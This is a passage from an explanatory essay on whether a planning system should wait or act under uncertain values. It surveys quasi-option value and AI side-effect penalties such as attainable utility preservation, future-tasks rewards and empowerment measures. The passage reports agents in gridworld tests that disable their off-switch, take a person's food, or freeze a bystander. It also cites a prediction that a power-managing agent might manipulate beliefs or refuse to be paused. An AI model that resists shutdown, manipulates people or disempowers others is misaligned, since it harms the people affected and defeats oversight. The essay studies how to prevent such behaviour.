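Delay usually makes results worse, though, and the original table suggests by how much. Late small works scores 5 points less than small works for prosperity, 5 less for nature and 15 less for community continuity. If every plan loses the same amounts by starting late, the average loss is 0.45 × 5 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.20 × 15 = 7 points. Waiting then scores 83, which is 30 more than building the dam now.

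Economists have used the term quasi-option value for both the 37 and the 30. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning, which gives 83 − 46 = 37. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the best choice available now, which gives 30. By Fisher and Hanemann's definition the value is never negative, but waiting can still be a mistake if the loss from waiting exceeds the value of the information.

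Fisher and Hanemann also point out that a correct analysis already includes this value, so it shouldn't be added as an extra benefit. The full list of plans would contain "study the valley for five years, then build whatever the findings favour". *Metis AI* (2026) argues that most AI systems commit too early because they maximise expected value as if each decision were made once and for all. Maximising expected value gives the right answer once the list of plans includes waiting, so the fault is more in the list than in expected value.

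Building small works during the five-year wait could also be worth more than doing nothing. The option scores only 45 as a permanent plan, but as a first step it would protect the families from some of the floods while leaving both large projects possible.

### When the evidence is unreliable

No study will prove that nature is the right standard, so suppose instead that waiting produces a finding in favour of one of the three value structures. The finding is correct 60 per cent of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to favour either of the other two. We can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the new credence in each structure.

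| Finding favours | Chance of this finding | New credences (prosperity, nature, community) | Best plan | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | 0.38 | 0.71, 0.18, 0.11 | Dam | 75 |
| Nature | 0.34 | 0.26, 0.62, 0.12 | Wetland | 68 |
| Community continuity | 0.28 | 0.32, 0.25, 0.43 | Dam | 49 |

The average is about 65.4, so the evidence adds 12.4 points instead of 37. Delay takes away 7 points, so the system gains only 5.4 by waiting. If delay took away 14 points, waiting would be worse than acting immediately.

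If the finding were correct 80 per cent of the time, waiting would gain about 17 points after subtracting the loss from delay. At 50 per cent, the evidence is worth slightly less than 7 points, which is less than the loss from delay, so the system should build the dam now. Below about 38 per cent, no finding would change the choice, so the evidence is worth nothing.

Evidence may never resolve some doubts about values. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which argues that some AI systems may have interests, warns of "potentially permanent moral uncertainty" because we may never establish which theory of welfare is true. The OECD notes that waiting has no benefit if it can't reduce ignorance.

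Other evidence becomes available only if someone acts. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth developing. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development, but not necessarily for full development. In the valley, the system could restore one meadow and see how residents respond.

The planner may also learn about future people's wishes. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason for conservation, and that under certain conditions this uncertainty has the same effect as a lower discount rate. But a dam would help create the preferences of the people who later judge it.

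Estimates of the value of waiting are scarce and vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forests' worldwide benefits. By contrast, a survey asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The compensation they wanted for giving up a year in which to learn more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

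### Penalising changes in what the agent can achieve

These calculations require a list of value structures with credences. A designer may suspect that a reward function is wrong without being able to list the alternatives. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation for this situation. The agent pursues its main goal but pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

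$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then did its best for that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the valley's planner pursues only prosperity, scored from 0 to 1, and the auxiliary goals are the three original value structures. If it does nothing this year, the best scores it can still reach on those goals are 100, 100 and 50, for a total of 250. If it builds the dam, they are 100, 0 and 40. The loss of 110 is 0.44 of the total, so the dam's penalty is 0.44λ. Small works has no penalty if a crew can easily remove it. The dam then scores 1 − 0.44λ and small works 0.45, so the planner chooses small works only if λ is above 1.25. The method does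 not determine whether λ should be that high.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch or blocking a moving pallet. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards.

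| Version of the agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compares with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Compares with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalises only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
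| Has no model for looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The method compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which avoids the failures of two other baselines. An agent that compares the present with the starting state tries to stop changes it didn't cause, such as the pallet moving. An agent that compares the present with a world where it never acted rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break, since the vase would have broken without it. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because escaping shutdown makes an agent more able to pursue almost any goal.

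The auxiliary goals in these tests were random, and as few as five were enough. That is encouraging for a designer who can't name the right values, but the rooms contained only a few objects, and the full method had a perfect model of each room. When λ was above 1, the agent without a model never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and with it the chance to pursue anything else.

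### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s, and β sets the weight on future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. A task that has become impossible contributes nothing.

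On its own, this reward encourages interference. In one gridworld, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a person who will eat it. If the person ate it, every future task involving sushi would be impossible, so the agent takes it away.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add a baseline plan, such as doing nothing from the start. They replace $N_i(s)$ with the larger of $N_i(s)$ and $N_i(s')$, where $s'$ is the state the baseline plan would have led to. With γ = 0.9, a task that takes 2 steps from the agent's state but 5 from the baseline state counts for 0.59 instead of 0.81. A task that is impossible from the baseline state counts for 0, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi for later.

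They compared this with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box pushed into corner | Two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
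| Future tasks with baseline, neural network estimate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Rewarding an agent for returning to the start fails when the task requires an irreversible step. The agent loses the whole reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid further damage. The future-tasks reward still distinguishes a small loss from a large one. But on a puzzle with three boxes, the exact version of this reward ran out of memory, and the network-based agent caused about one unwanted effect per episode.

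Starting the baseline at the beginning also catches some delayed effects that attainable utility preservation misses. Suppose an agent must open its front door to go to a shop, and the wind will then break a vase unless the agent closes the door. A stepwise penalty applies when the agent opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The future-tasks agent still compares the outcome with one in which the vase is intact, so it closes the door.

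However, the agent may undo its own useful work, as in the rescued vase case, unless the task reward covers keeping the vase intact. The proof that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere applies only where the result of every action is certain. As with the ParetoUD test, "doing nothing" can also be hard to define.

### Later versions

Work in 2025 and 2026 has kept the penalty but changed what it measures and how much it counts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that can't see the true state of the world. It ranks low impact fourth in a strict order, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lets overseers supply any kind of score in place of the Q-values, and adjusts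 λ during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes below a chosen level.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. The off-switch test suggests that this change carries a risk, because the version that penalised only losses of ability failed the test.

For language-model agents that use software tools, researchers now often classify actions by how reversible they are. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those the agent can only compensate for with some effort or loss, and those with no remedy. It argues that a better planner can't make an action easier to undo, so developers have to add undo functions to the tools or move irreversible steps later. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also proposes reversibility classes,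 while *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a graded score. Such labels suit deleting a file or sending a payment better than building a dam, whose effects depend on how people respond.

### Delay is also a choice

The valley's 7-point loss from delay is an average, so it doesn't show who loses most. On community continuity, each plan loses 15 points by starting late. The late wetland would score 35, late small works 30 and the late dam 25. The dam would score 40 if it were built now, and it is the lowest-scoring immediate plan, so every delayed plan is worse than every immediate one. Families who leave after another flood may not return, so waiting can also have irreversible effects.

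The OECD makes the same point about climate change. Money spent on controlling emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens while governments wait for better science cannot be undone either. A planner that treats "do nothing" as the safe option is in effect accepting the warming to avoid losing the money.

Waiting helps even less if the weights are shares of residents instead of credences. A study might measure these shares more accurately, but it wouldn't resolve the residents' disagreement. If nobody changes their mind, the dam still has the best weighted score after the wait, but that score falls from 53 to 46. Discussion during the wait might persuade some residents or produce a better compromise, but the planner would need a reason to expect either.

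An agent should be able to delay a decision when waiting is worthwhile. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that people often decline to choose when moral considerations are closely balanced, whereas language models usually commit to one option. A planner that relies on a language model's judgement may therefore never consider delay unless its designers include it as an option.

### Whose options?

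*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method protect "the agent's own options". In the sushi case, the agent hurts someone else by taking their lunch to keep its own future tasks possible. Attainable utility preservation discourages an agent from gathering resources, since it penalises gains in ability as well as losses, but it can still miss harm to other people. If the planning system took over the valley's sluice gates, it could still produce any water level the farmers might want, but the farmers could no longer set it themselves.

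*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of loss in 400 randomly generated gridworlds, where an assistant helped one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. The paper defined empowerment as how strongly a person's actions over the next three steps affect where things end up. It counted the bystander as disempowered if their empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

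The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of the gridworlds, depending on its abilities and training. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. When it tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, it disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of cases, often by freezing them whenever they came near the user. When it tried to maximise the user's empowerment, it did so in 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant maximising empowerment already expected the bystander to move about, so it had less reason to stop them.

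Yang and colleagues then had an assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 new layouts, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. The experiment gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not determine whom to favour.

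*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) extends the idea to people in general. It predicts that an agent managing human power would ask for confirmation before causing irreversible change, but might also manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to be paused, or move power from some people to others if this raised the total.

A total of this kind can also fail to show which options people have lost. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same when one set of reachable outcomes replaces another. If a family lost the choice between two fields to farm and gained a choice between two flats in town, the measure could show no loss.
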